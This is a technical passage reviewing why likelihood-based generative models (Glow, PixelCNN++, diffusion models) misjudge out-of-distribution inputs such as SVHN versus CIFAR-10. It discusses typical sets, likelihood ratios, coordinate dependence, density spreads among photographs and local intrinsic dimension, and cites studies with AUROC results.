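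Detectors can do well on the standard image benchmarks by picking up differences in texture. Wang and colleagues concluded this from the success of their linear model, which cannot recognise what a picture shows. Detection is much harder when the normal and foreign images differ less in texture. With CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as foreign, the AUROC was 0.548 for the two-sided test, 0.571 for the better form of density of states estimation and 0.477 for *SCOPED*. Morningstar and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down. A person would notice the change at once, but none of the six scores they computed with Glow had an AUROC above 0.54.

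## Objections to both: faulty models and arbitrary coordinates

A two-sided test gives better results, but it doesn't explain why house numbers get such high likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues attribute these likelihoods to faulty models. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, even with unlimited samples. If so, house numbers have zero density under that distribution, and a plain threshold on the true density would separate the two collections perfectly. The high-density rule would then only need a better model, and typical sets would be unnecessary.

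The support of a source is the set of inputs it can produce. Zhang and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the supports of photographs and house numbers do not overlap, though they concede that this cannot be tested. The typical-set explanation requires an overlap, because it places house numbers in a region that has hardly any volume but where the true distribution of photographs has a high density.

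If the distributions of normal and anomalous data overlap, two awkward consequences follow. No test could be perfect, because some inputs could have come from either distribution, and a wrong model could detect anomalies better than the true distribution. To demonstrate the latter, researchers treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution, generated 40,000 images from it and briefly trained a smaller Glow on them. The smaller model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per pixel value against 3.45 for the original, but it was better at detecting celebrity faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

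Neither consequence is a strong reason to reject overlap. Two Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions that share a centre but have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 overlap everywhere, yet the best test confuses them less than once in 10^149 inputs. A wrong model can also detect better in the earlier example of bell curves centred at 0 and 2, and those curves are plausible.

### A small error in probability

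Glow could be badly wrong about house numbers even though its samples never look like them. Zhang and colleagues show how with a toy model. The true distribution gives equal probability to each of a million normal items and none to 10,000 foreign items. The model wrongly assigns 1 per cent of the probability to the foreign items, spread evenly among them. Each normal item then has a probability of 0.99 × 10^−6 and each foreign item has 10^−6, so every foreign item is more probable than every normal one. Yet the average log-likelihood of normal data falls only from −13.82 to −13.83.

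In general, with n normal and m foreign items, the ranking reverses once the misplaced share of probability exceeds m/(n + m). With only 100 foreign items, a share of 0.01 per cent is enough to reverse it, and the log-likelihood falls to −13.8156.

For images, the necessary share could be far smaller still. Suppose a house number takes one bit less per pixel value to specify than a photograph. With 3072 pixel values per image, there would be 2^3072 times as many possible photographs as possible house numbers. A model could then make each house number 2^3000 times as probable as a photograph and still generate a house number only about once in 5 × 10^21 samples. The error would not show up in the model's samples or in its likelihood on held-out photographs.

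Supporters of typical sets use the same arithmetic to argue that a region can have high density but almost no probability. Both sides can agree that this describes the model, but they disagree about whether it also describes the true distribution.

Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++ on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST with an added penalty for giving high likelihoods to MNIST's handwritten digits. Over five runs, the average AUROC against digits was 1.000, compared with 0.097 after ordinary training. The average log-likelihood of held-out clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562, so this kind of network can fit clothing almost as well without ranking digits above it. But the experiment doesn't show which version gives digits the more accurate likelihoods, because pictures of clothing contain almost no information about what those likelihoods should be. It also used digits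 in training, which is impossible when the anomalies are unknown.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Ordinary training does little to prevent such errors. It minimizes the divergence KL(P‖p_θ), which becomes infinite if the model rules out something in the data but increases very little if the model spreads some probability over inputs that never occur.

Where the misplaced probability goes depends on the design of the network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied coupling layers, the building blocks of Glow and of an earlier flow called RealNVP. A coupling layer works as follows:

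1. It divides the pixels into two groups, for instance like the black and white squares of a chessboard, and leaves one group unchanged.
2. From the unchanged group, a neural network computes a prediction and a scale s for each pixel in the other group.
3. The layer subtracts the prediction from the pixel and multiplies what is left by e^s.

The log-likelihood includes the sum of these scales, so large scales raise it. But multiplying a large remainder by a large factor produces an improbable noise vector, which lowers the likelihood. An image therefore gets a high likelihood if the network predicts its hidden pixels accurately.

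With the chessboard pattern, the colour of neighbouring pixels is a good prediction for most pixels, in digits as well as in clothing. Kirichenko and colleagues observed especially large scales in plain backgrounds and large patches of one colour. They also hid the whole top or bottom half of the image. A flow trained only on clothing still reconstructed the hidden half of a digit, which it could not have guessed from the other half. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it.

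Later results show that the problem is not limited to coupling layers. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* reports an AUROC of 0.026 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with a residual flow, which is designed differently. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, scoring images by how well the model removed added noise. The model failed badly at detecting pictures of textures, and often restored noisy textures accurately although it had never trained on them. It did reasonably well on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals.

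These findings explain the high likelihoods but don't show whether the models are wrong. Neighbouring pixels are similar in photographs, and even more similar in images of house numbers, so a perfect model would use this similarity too.

### Simple sources under a perfect model

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, argue that a perfect model can produce the reversal too. Under a perfect model p of the normal source P, their decomposition from earlier reduces, for samples from a foreign source Q, to

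average log p(x) = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖P).

For normal data, the average is −H(P). The foreign source therefore scores higher on average whenever H(Q) + KL(Q‖P) is less than H(P).

Foreign data can score higher than normal data even when the model is exact. For example, the normal source P could be a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the foreign source Q a Gaussian with the same centre and standard deviation 0.5, both in 3,072 dimensions. Q has 3,072 × log 2, or 2,129 nats, less entropy than P, and the divergence KL(Q‖P) is 977 nats. The average log-density under the model is therefore 2,129 − 977 = 1,152 nats higher for samples from Q than for samples from P.

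Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that most foreign inputs score higher than most normal ones, which a higher average alone does not guarantee. If the average difference is μ and the variances of the two sets of log-likelihoods add up to v, a random foreign input scores higher than a random normal one with probability at least 1 − v/μ². Here v is 1,632, so the probability is at least 99.8 per cent.

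A typicality test would easily catch this narrow source, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the test can fail when the entropy and divergence terms cancel out. This happens if the centre of the narrow Gaussian is moved 48 units away from that of the wide one. Its samples are then slightly noisy copies of a single picture, but their squared distance from the wide Gaussian's centre averages 48² + 3,072/4 = 3,072, the same as for normal samples. These distances also vary less than those of normal samples, so the foreign inputs look more typical than the normal ones, and the two-sided test has an AUROC of about 0.37.

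The entropy explanation works only if the supports overlap. If they do not, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, and a perfect model would give house numbers a log-likelihood of minus infinity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that real models do not do this, which suggests that poor fit may be part of the problem.

### Comparing two likelihoods

If simplicity inflates the likelihood, one remedy is to subtract a second log-likelihood that simplicity inflates in the same way. A likelihood-ratio detector scores an input by log p(x) − log r(x), where r is the density under a background model R. Averaged over a source Q, the score is

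KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P),

because the entropy of Q appears in both log-likelihoods and cancels out. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem discuss three choices of background. Ren and colleagues train a model on randomly altered copies of the normal images, Schirrmeister and colleagues train one on millions of unrelated images, and Serrà and colleagues use an image compressor such as PNG. A compressor can play this role because its code length takes the place of −log r(x). It stores a plain image in few bits, which offsets the high likelihood that the model gives to the same image.

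The Gaussian example shows how this can change the verdict on the mode. Let u be an image's average squared difference from mid-grey, in units that make the average of u equal to 1 for normal images. Suppose a compressor encodes each image with a Gaussian of variance u. Ignoring the few nats needed to transmit u itself, the ratio for an image with d values is

(d/2) · (1 + log u − u).

This is zero at u = 1, the shell where samples lie, and negative on both sides. The narrow source centred on mid-grey has u close to 0.25 and scores about −977. The grey picture has the lowest score possible. A one-sided threshold on this ratio is therefore a two-sided test on the original density. In Steinwart and colleagues' terms, the rule still accepts regions of high density, but relative to a reference that assigns high density to simple images. The test still misses the narrow source centred 48 units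 away, because its u is close to 1 and this compressor cannot exploit the repeated picture.

The background model must fit foreign data about as well as it fits normal data. If it fits foreign data much worse, KL(Q‖R) is large and raises that data's score. The table shows how uneven the results can be, using AUROCs from *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox*, where Kim and Yoon compared several scores using the same kind of residual flow. SPEM is their own method, and the score in the last column doesn't use likelihood.

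| Normal data | Foreign data | Likelihood | Two-sided test | Ratio | SPEM | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.949 | 0.446 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.608 | 0.183 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.087 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

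The ratio fixes the original failure on house numbers, but it does far worse than plain likelihood when handwritten digits are the normal data and clothing is anomalous.

Kim and Yoon, whose paper first appeared in February 2026, correct for entropy by adding noise to the images. In a preliminary experiment with Glow, they added noise only to the house numbers, and the AUROC approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, or roughly 2.5 grey levels out of 256. In practice, a detector has no labels showing which inputs are foreign, so their method, SPEM, uses a network trained on ImageNet to measure each input's similarity to the closest training image. It adds stronger noise to less similar inputs, then computes the likelihood. This raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.0256 to 0.9915.

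Most of that success seems to come from the similarity measure, which scored 0.9954 by itself. A version that discarded the image and gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength scored 0.9942, so the flow was in effect measuring how much noise the method had added.

Kim and Yoon also tested simulated similarities that were only moderately accurate. With house numbers as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, SPEM scored 0.82 using these similarities, and the similarities alone scored 0.76, but the unaltered likelihood gets 0.997 on the same pair. The experiments are good evidence that entropy strongly affects likelihood, but weaker evidence that a corrected likelihood is useful for detection.

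### Radius, area and flow

A separate objection applies to any density, however accurate. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that, with unlimited data, whether an object is anomalous should not depend on how someone records it, provided that the record loses no information. Density breaks this principle. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of scale in one dimension, the new density is

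p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

A change of units, as from metres to centimetres, leaves the ranking of densities alone, but an uneven stretch can alter it.

Suppose a factory makes pipes whose radius x lies between 0 and 1, with probability density 2x. An inspector might instead record a pipe's cross-sectional area, which is proportional to x², or its flow rate for slow, smooth water flow, which is proportional to x⁴. Any one of these three measurements determines the other two.

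| Scale | Density | Pipe with x = 0.1 | Pipe with x = 0.9 | Tenth of pipes with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius, x | 2x | 0.2 | 1.8 | The narrowest |
| Area, x² | 1 | 1 | 1 | None, all are equal |
| Flow, x⁴ | 1/(2x²) | 50 | 0.62 | The widest |

The high-density rule rejects the narrowest pipes if the inspector records the radius and the widest if he records the flow, even though the pipes and their probabilities are the same in both cases.

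Typicality also depends on the scale. A typicality test with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent happens to reject the narrowest tenth of pipes on both the radius and flow scales. On the area scale, every pipe has a surprise equal to the entropy, so the test accepts them all. A change of scale can also make the test reject any tenth of the pipes. For example, stretching the area scale tenfold between 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the density there to 0.1 and leaves it at 1 elsewhere. The high-density rule and the typicality test then both reject the pipes in that range, although they are ordinary.

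Le Lan and Dinh prove that this works in any number of dimensions. For a distribution with positive density on a convex space, one can choose almost any continuous positive score and construct coordinates in which the density equals that score, and changing a single coordinate is enough. They also show that in two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the distribution unchanged. Converting data to a standard Gaussian, as a flow does, therefore does not determine which inputs are normal.

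A change of coordinates does not affect the density ratio, because it divides both densities by the same factor. Relabelling discrete data also leaves their probabilities unchanged. This limits how much of the failure on images the objection can explain, since PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values and still gives images of house numbers higher probabilities than photographs. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the choice of how to divide the data into discrete values can be just as arbitrary.

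Zhang and colleagues answer that a point outside the support has zero density in any coordinates, so changing coordinates cannot raise its density above that of a normal point. Le Lan and Dinh object that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the photographs would give every possible image positive density.

The objection is correct, but the resulting density may be tiny. Suppose an image of a house number differs from the nearest possible photograph by 25 grey levels at every pixel value, and the noise has a standard deviation of one level. The noise then lowers the image's log-density by 3,072 × 25²/2, or 960,000 nats. The entropy of images with 3,072 values of 8 bits each is at most about 17,000 nats, so neither the image's simplicity nor any ordinary choice of coordinates could make up the difference. If house numbers are that far from every possible photograph, the models are badly wrong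 about them, but nobody knows the range of possible photographs well enough to check.

### The limits of a single score

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues about blind spots applies to any score of a single input, not only to scores based on density. It requires only that some different inputs share a score. To construct an undetectable foreign source, the proof keeps the distribution of scores the same and changes how often each input occurs among those that share a score.

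If a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, moving all the heads to the front of a sequence of 100 tosses does not change the sequence's probability under that coin. Likelihood and typicality tests therefore cannot distinguish the sorted sequences from real ones, although a person would see the difference immediately. Counting the changes between heads and tails would detect the sorting, but some other source would have the usual number of changes and differ in another way.

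Zhang and colleagues add that the typicality score is no better than chance whenever the log-likelihood is no better than chance. This is true if the two sources have the same distribution of log-likelihoods, as the sorted and unsorted sequences do. But a plain threshold on the log-likelihood can have an AUROC of 0.5 even when the distributions differ, and a two-sided test can then do better than chance. For example, if the log-likelihoods of both sources follow bell curves with the same mean, but the curve for the foreign source is twice as wide, the two-sided test has an AUROC of 0.70.

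The theorem supports neither definition of normal data over the other. It means that anyone making a claim about detection has to specify which foreign sources matter. Zhang and colleagues choose sources outside the support, which a threshold on the true density detects perfectly.

Li and colleagues likewise object that a model of normal data leaves out the density of foreign data. In one experiment, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features an ImageNet classifier computes from its images. Detection of foreign images steadily improved as they deliberately made the fit worse.

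They mainly criticize detectors built from classifiers, which measure whether an input has unusual features or gets an uncertain label, not whether it comes from another source. When they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a detector based on its features had an AUROC of only 0.537 for detecting dogs, because the network had not needed to learn how dogs differ from cats.

A Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions illustrates their point that the choice among notions of typicality can be arbitrary. The origin has an atypical length but a typical average, zero. The point with every coordinate equal to 1 has a typical length, but its average is 55 standard deviations from zero. Li and colleagues give another example with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model of breed frequencies gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability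 of each cat breed. That difference is irrelevant to detecting horses, for which a model that records only "dog" or "cat" would work better.

Training a classifier with an extra category for foreign inputs addresses the right question more directly, but its success depends on which foreign inputs it is trained on. Li and colleagues trained one to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

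## Whether real data behave like a high-dimensional Gaussian

The case for typical sets depends on a condition that high-dimensional Gaussians easily meet but real data may not. If H is the entropy, m the surprise at the mode and s the standard deviation of the surprises of samples, then s must be much smaller than H − m. A narrow band of surprises around H then contains nearly all samples and excludes the mode, so a two-sided test can reject the mode while rejecting few samples.

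If the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, H − m grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, while s grows in proportion to √d. For a standard Gaussian, H − m is √(d/2) times s, or about 22 times s at d = 1,000. The spread s grows more slowly because unusually predictable coordinates offset unusually unpredictable ones. This may not happen in photographs. A picture of a clear sky is more predictable than average at thousands of pixels at once, and the rest of the picture isn't necessarily less predictable to compensate.

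### Two Gaussians of different widths

*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) uses a simple distribution that fails the condition, an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 4. Samples from the narrow Gaussian lie about 32 from the centre and have surprises near 1,420 nats, while samples from the wide one lie about 126 away and have surprises near 2,806 nats. Within each group, the surprises have a standard deviation of only 22 nats.

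The entropy of the mixture is 2,113 nats, which is 31 of those standard deviations from either group. Only points at a distance of 48.9 from the centre have that surprise. The narrow Gaussian produces a sample that far from the centre less than once in 10^112 draws, and the wide one produces a sample that close to it even less often. A narrow typical set therefore contains practically no samples, as with the source that picks a fair or a biased coin at the start. For the mixture as a whole, H − m is only 1.7 times s.

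A two-sided test can still accept both groups if its band is wide enough, but the band then also includes the empty space between them. If anomalies come from a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 2, their surprises are near 2,431 nats, about 318 from the entropy, while those of normal samples are about 693 from it. The test therefore rates practically every anomaly as more typical than every normal sample, and its AUROC is close to 0. A plain density threshold has an AUROC of 0.5, because the anomalies have lower density than half of the normal data and higher density than the other half. The celebrity faces that looked more typical than genuine CIFAR-10 photographs were a milder case of the same problem.

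A detector could avoid this by learning that the surprises of normal data have a distribution with two peaks, as density of states estimation can. But it would then compare an input's surprise with that distribution rather than with the entropy.

### The Gaussian mirage

The Gaussian mirage fails the condition without having separate groups. One can draw a standard Gaussian sample in d dimensions by picking a random direction and then drawing a radius from the chi distribution, which peaks at √(d−1). The mirage keeps the random direction but draws the radius from a half-normal distribution with scale √d, which peaks at zero. Its average squared distance from the centre is d, the same as the Gaussian's. People who imagine a high-dimensional Gaussian as a ball with most of its samples near the middle are roughly picturing the mirage.

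The density of the mirage at distance r is the density of the distance divided by the surface area of a sphere of that radius:

p(x) ∝ exp(−r²/(2d)) / r^(d−1).

The division by r^(d−1) makes the density infinite at the centre whenever d is above 1. It also controls the spread of the surprises. Apart from a constant, the surprise is

r²/(2d) + (d−1) · log r.

The logarithm of the distance has a standard deviation of 1.11 in any number of dimensions, so the surprise has a standard deviation of about 1.11(d−1). That standard deviation grows as fast as d, so adding dimensions does not bring the surprises closer together in relative terms. At d = 3,072, the densities of the middle 90 per cent of samples span a factor of about 10^4,592, compared with 10^56 for a Gaussian.

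The surprise equals the entropy at a distance of about 0.53√d from the centre, between the mode at 0 and the average distance of 0.80√d. Few samples are near that distance. In high dimensions, only about 7 per cent of the mirage's samples have a surprise within 0.1 nats per dimension of the entropy, whereas practically all of a Gaussian's do at d = 3,072. In any number of dimensions, 38 per cent of the mirage's samples are within 0.5√d of the centre, where samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never are.

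Any band wide enough to contain most of the mirage's samples covers an enormous range of densities, so we learn little about an input from knowing that it falls in the band. The mirage is spherically symmetric like the Gaussian, with the same centre and the same average squared distance from it, yet its samples are not typical in Shannon's sense. A high number of dimensions is therefore not enough to make samples typical.

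### A network that outputs log-probabilities

To tell whether photographs are more like the Gaussian or the mirage, we have to measure their density, which is slow with ordinary diffusion models. These models learn the gradient of the log-density, which describes how density changes between an image and its near neighbours. A gradient learned only where there are data does not determine the relative density of groups separated by a gap. Guth and colleagues trained a small network to match gradients on 100,000 samples from the two-width mixture. It learned the gradient well on both shells but got their relative density wrong.

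Their alternative, dual score matching, trains a network to output a surprise U(y, t) for a noisy image y, where t is the variance of the noise added to a clean image x. It works as follows:

1. The gradient of U with respect to the image should equal (y − x)/t on average. This is the usual training of a diffusion model to remove noise.
2. The derivative of U with respect to t should equal d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²) on average. This ties the surprises at different noise levels together.
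3. At the highest noise level, the images are almost pure Gaussian noise, whose entropy has a known formula. Adding a constant to U makes its average there match that entropy, and the second condition carries the same constant down to clean images.

Groups that are far apart in clean data merge with enough noise, so the network can compare them through the noisier levels. On the mixture, the method recovered the true density, including the part that gradients alone had missed.

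Guth and colleagues then trained the network on ImageNet64, which consists of ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels. On held-out colour images, its average surprise was 3.36 bits per value. The other models they list range from 2.99 for a recent flow to 3.81 for Glow. Differences in preparing the images and converting densities to probabilities can shift such figures by half a bit or more. The network takes 12 seconds to score 50,000 images, while a standard diffusion model would need over three hours.

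The scores of individual images can be wrong even when the average is good. To check them, Guth and colleagues split the training images into two halves, trained a network on each and compared the networks' scores for the same images. The two networks disagreed widely when each had 10 or 100 training images, but gave nearly identical scores when each had 100,000. They needed more data to agree on images with high log-probabilities.

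The agreement shows that the scores don't depend on which photographs were in the training set. The scores could still be wrong, as Guth and colleagues acknowledge, because both networks have the same design and could share the same errors.

### The spread among photographs

The main measurements use greyscale versions of the 50,000 test images, each with 4,096 pixels. Guth and colleagues give log-probabilities in decibels per dimension, a scale on which a rise of 10 multiplies the density by 10 for every pixel, or by 10^4,096 in total. The test images average 11.4 and span 34.4, so the densest image is about 10^14,000 times as dense as the least dense. For comparison, 50,000 samples from a Gaussian with as many dimensions would span about 0.4 decibels.

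The log-probabilities form a single lopsided hump with a long tail of high values. They closely follow a Gumbel distribution, which usually describes the largest of many independent random numbers. An average of many independent contributions would instead follow a symmetric bell curve. Guth and colleagues have no explanation for the fit, but they note that a simple round distribution, closely related to the mirage, also produces it if the distance from the centre is exponentially distributed.

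The table compares the spreads in 4,096 dimensions. The figure for photographs comes from the fitted Gumbel curve.

| Distribution | Standard deviation of the log-density (nats) | Per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 45 | 0.01 |
| Gaussians of widths 1 and 4, mixed equally | 2,840 | 0.69 |
| Greyscale photographs from ImageNet64 | 3,800 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian mirage | 4,550 | 1.11 |

Errors in the network probably explain little of the spread in log-probability among the photographs. That spread is equivalent to 1.35 bits per pixel, while the two networks trained on separate data differed by about 0.03 bits. The images are also ordered as one would expect. Those with the highest density show a small object on a blank, often white, background, and those with the lowest are full of fine texture. Brightness hardly affects the log-probability, but raising the contrast lowers it.

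The test set contains so many low-density photographs because they occupy a far larger volume than high-density ones. Images from across the range appear in a set of only 50,000, so a region where the density is 10^14,000 times higher must have a volume smaller by nearly the same factor.

This also affects the counting argument for typical sets. Under Shannon's theorem, the entropy determines the size of the smallest set that holds most of the probability. For the photographs, an entropy of −11.4 decibels per dimension suggests a set that fills about 10^−4,670 of the cube of all possible images. But the smallest set with 95 per cent of the probability must include photographs with log-probabilities as low as about 6.1. Based on the Gumbel curve, this set is roughly 10^2,200 times larger than the entropy suggests. Because log-probabilities don't concentrate around their average, the entropy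 determines neither the log-probability of a usual photograph nor the volume that photographs occupy.

### Grey pictures and genuine outliers

A plain medium-grey image scored higher than any of the example photographs, apparently at about 47.5 decibels per dimension. This is around 9 standard deviations above the average photograph, so the grey image stands out less than the mode of a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, which is 45 standard deviations above the average sample.

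The scores have a much longer upper tail than a bell curve, so nine standard deviations is not as conclusive as it would be if they followed one. If the Gumbel curve held that far out, about one photograph in 160,000 would score as high as the grey picture. Both figures are rough, since Guth and colleagues warn that their training does not control the network's output away from the data and that the network may be unreliable for detecting foreign inputs.

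They also trained networks on CelebA and CIFAR-10, and the distributions had the same lopsided shape. Some of the greyscale face images with unusually low log-probabilities were corrupted files. In CIFAR-10, which consists of colour photographs, the images with unusually high log-probabilities were greyscale. A test that flags only low densities could catch the corrupted files but would rate the greyscale photographs as the most normal. A two-sided test could catch both, though a greyscale photograph in a colour collection is not necessarily an error.

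### Dimension that depends on the picture

Under the manifold hypothesis, a common alternative to the Gaussian picture, natural data lie on or near a curved sheet with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The surface of a balloon, for example, is a two-dimensional sheet in three-dimensional space. Near any point on such a sheet, data can vary in only a few independent directions, and the number of those directions is the local intrinsic dimension.

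Guth and colleagues measure the dimension of the data around an image by adding noise to the image and removing as much of it as possible. If the image lies on a flat sheet with k dimensions, the best possible denoiser can remove noise that points away from the sheet, where there are no genuine images, but not noise along the sheet, which produces another plausible image. With noise of variance t, the remaining squared error is about k·t, so dividing the error by t gives about k.

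At each noise level over a wide range, the local dimension of the example images varied from almost zero to nearly the full 4,096. Photographs with high log-probabilities had few local dimensions even at small noise levels, while densely textured ones had nearly the full number even at fairly large noise levels. The dimension also changed with the noise level, so a photograph does not have a single local dimension. Pixel values come in steps of 1/256, which limits what the measurements can show at the smallest scales.

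Guth and colleagues conclude that their results contradict two conventional assumptions, that log-probabilities concentrate and that images lie on one low-dimensional sheet. The evidence against concentration is stronger, because it comes directly from the scores of 50,000 images and the measured spread differs greatly from a Gaussian's. The evidence on dimension is more indirect, and a version of the manifold hypothesis with many sheets of different dimensions could still hold.

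Two of the three also worked on a follow-up, *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method to noise correlated between pixels. One network can then help repair images with different kinds of blur or missing areas, and compute the density of a possible repair. The follow-up's purpose is to restore images, not to measure the spread of their log-probabilities.

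### Density on a thin sheet

Sheets of different dimensions can produce extreme differences in density. Suppose that data lie on a flat sheet with k dimensions in a space with D dimensions, and that a little Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ blurs them in each of the other D − k directions. Squeezing a bell curve to width σ multiplies its peak by 1/σ, so the density on the sheet is proportional to

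σ^−(D−k).

As σ shrinks, this grows without limit, and it grows faster for sheets with fewer dimensions. In the limit, the density with respect to the full volume is infinite on the sheets and zero everywhere else.

Now suppose that 999,999 out of every million samples come from a sheet with 100 dimensions and the remaining one comes from a separate sheet with 10. Along each sheet, the data follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The ratio of the rare sheet's density to the common sheet's is then

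10^−6 · σ^−(D−10) / σ^−(D−100) = 10^−6 · σ^−90.

At σ = 0.01, this is 10^−6 × 10^180 = 10^174. The total number of dimensions D cancels out. The rare sheet is denser for any σ below about 0.86, so the blur does not need to be very small.

The blur can come from the data, such as noise in a camera's sensor, or from the model, since a normalizing flow spreads some density over the whole space. A high-density region would include the centre of the rare sheet before any part of the common one. A two-sided test would reject the rare sheet as too dense, although one genuine sample in a million comes from it. Rejecting that sheet is better only if foreign inputs fall on it more often than once in a million.

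Guth and colleagues make a similar point about how common different kinds of data are. If a kind of data makes up a share f of the total and fills a region of width r in each of d dimensions, its surprise is about d · log r − log f. Only the first term grows with the dimension. Among images with 4,096 pixels, a kind that is a million times rarer than another has the same density if its region is 0.34 per cent narrower in each dimension. Guth and colleagues think this explains why models can give foreign images higher densities than their own training data.

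A density model can be accurate by ordinary standards and still be useless for estimating frequencies. An error of 0.1 decibels per dimension is small compared with the range of 34.4 decibels among photographs, but over 4,096 pixels it adds up to an error in the density of a factor of 10^41.

### Likelihood together with local dimension

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, use thin sheets to explain why a model can give house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs but never generate a house number. Their simplest example is a three-dimensional model with two Gaussian pieces far apart. The common piece is a disc, wide in two directions and thin in the third. The rare piece, which has probability δ, is a rod, wide in one direction and thin in the other two. If the standard deviation is σ in the wide directions and ε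 in the thin ones, the rod is denser than the disc when ε is smaller than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 1/100 and ε = 1/1,000, the rod is about ten times as dense as the disc but produces only one sample in a hundred.

They apply the same reasoning to images. Simple foreign images vary in fewer independent ways than the training images, so a model can give them a high density over a region with very little volume. If the foreign images were more complex than the training images, a high density on them would take up a large share of the probability, and the model would start generating them. This explains why the reversal happens when a model trained on photographs is tested on house numbers, but not when a model trained on house numbers is tested on photographs.

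The explanation draws on both sides of the earlier dispute. Like Zhang and colleagues, Kamkari and colleagues assume that genuine and foreign images don't overlap, so they treat a high density on foreign images as an error in the model. Like the supporters of typical sets, they expect that regions of high density can hold little probability mass. They rely on earlier work, including that of Kirichenko and colleagues, to explain why the errors fall on real house numbers rather than elsewhere. In their experiments, a flow trained on images of clothing assigned notably lower likelihoods to its own samples than to handwritten digits.

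Their test needs only the trained model and no examples of foreign data:

1. Compute the likelihood of the input.
2. Estimate the local intrinsic dimension of the model's density at that input.
3. Accept the input as normal only if both numbers are high.

A low likelihood means the model puts little density at that point. If the likelihood is high but the dimension is low, the density covers too little volume to hold much probability. The dimension can be understood as how quickly the probability inside a small ball grows with its radius. Around a point on a k-dimensional sheet, doubling the radius multiplies the probability by about 2^k, as long as the ball is wider than the sheet is thick. This factor is about 1,000 for 10 dimensions and 10^30 for 100.

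Methods that count neighbouring data points cannot estimate the dimension at a foreign image, because a model never generates samples near one. For diffusion models, Kamkari and colleagues describe a method by Stanczuk and others that uses the gradient of the log-density. It makes many slightly noisy copies of the image and computes the gradient at each. The gradients point back towards the sheet, so together they cover the directions that lead off it. Subtracting the number of independent directions they cover from the total number of dimensions gives the dimension of the sheet. As the noise goes to zero, the denoising measure used by Guth and colleagues approaches the same quantity.

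Kamkari and colleagues report that their test matches or outperforms the best earlier detectors built on the same generative models. Like the success of density of states estimation, this result supports the idea that the models contain information about volume that the likelihood alone leaves out.

Later measurements on photographs complicate the third step. In ImageNet64, genuine photographs with high densities also have few local dimensions. Guth and colleagues found that the probability around these images is of the same order as around densely textured ones, because the lower volume offsets the higher density. A plain photograph and an image of a house number could therefore both have high likelihood and low dimension, even though only the photograph comes from a region with a normal amount of probability. A detector with separate thresholds for likelihood and dimension would treat them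 alike. To tell them apart, it would have to judge whether an image's dimension is low for its density.

### Tables of measurements

Much of the data that people screen for anomalies, such as bank transactions or blood tests, comes in tables with one row per case and one column per measurement. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) looked for the reversal in 47 such datasets from ADBench, a standard benchmark. They trained a simple normalizing flow on half of the normal rows in each dataset, scored the rest by plain likelihood and compared the results with those of 13 other detectors.

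The flow had the highest average AUROC of the fourteen detectors, at 0.858, and the next best averaged 0.836. The flow scored below 0.5 on only one dataset, a set of yeast proteins, where its AUROC was 0.465. Eight other detectors also scored below 0.5 there.

Kim and colleagues count a result as a reversal only if most of the other detectors outperform the flow and even the smallest of their leads is large. None of the 47 datasets met this definition. The definition is lenient toward the flow, because one detector that barely outperforms it keeps a result from counting as a reversal. The conclusion holds regardless, since no detector outperformed the flow by more than 0.17 on any dataset. By comparison, other methods lead Glow's plain likelihood by more than 0.8 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

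The typicality test did worse than plain likelihood on tabular data, with an average AUROC of 0.818. On almost every dataset it made little difference or noticeably reduced the score, but on the yeast data it improved the AUROC by about 8 per cent. The formula a² + (1 − a)² predicts this improvement when a, the AUROC of a plain threshold, is 0.465.

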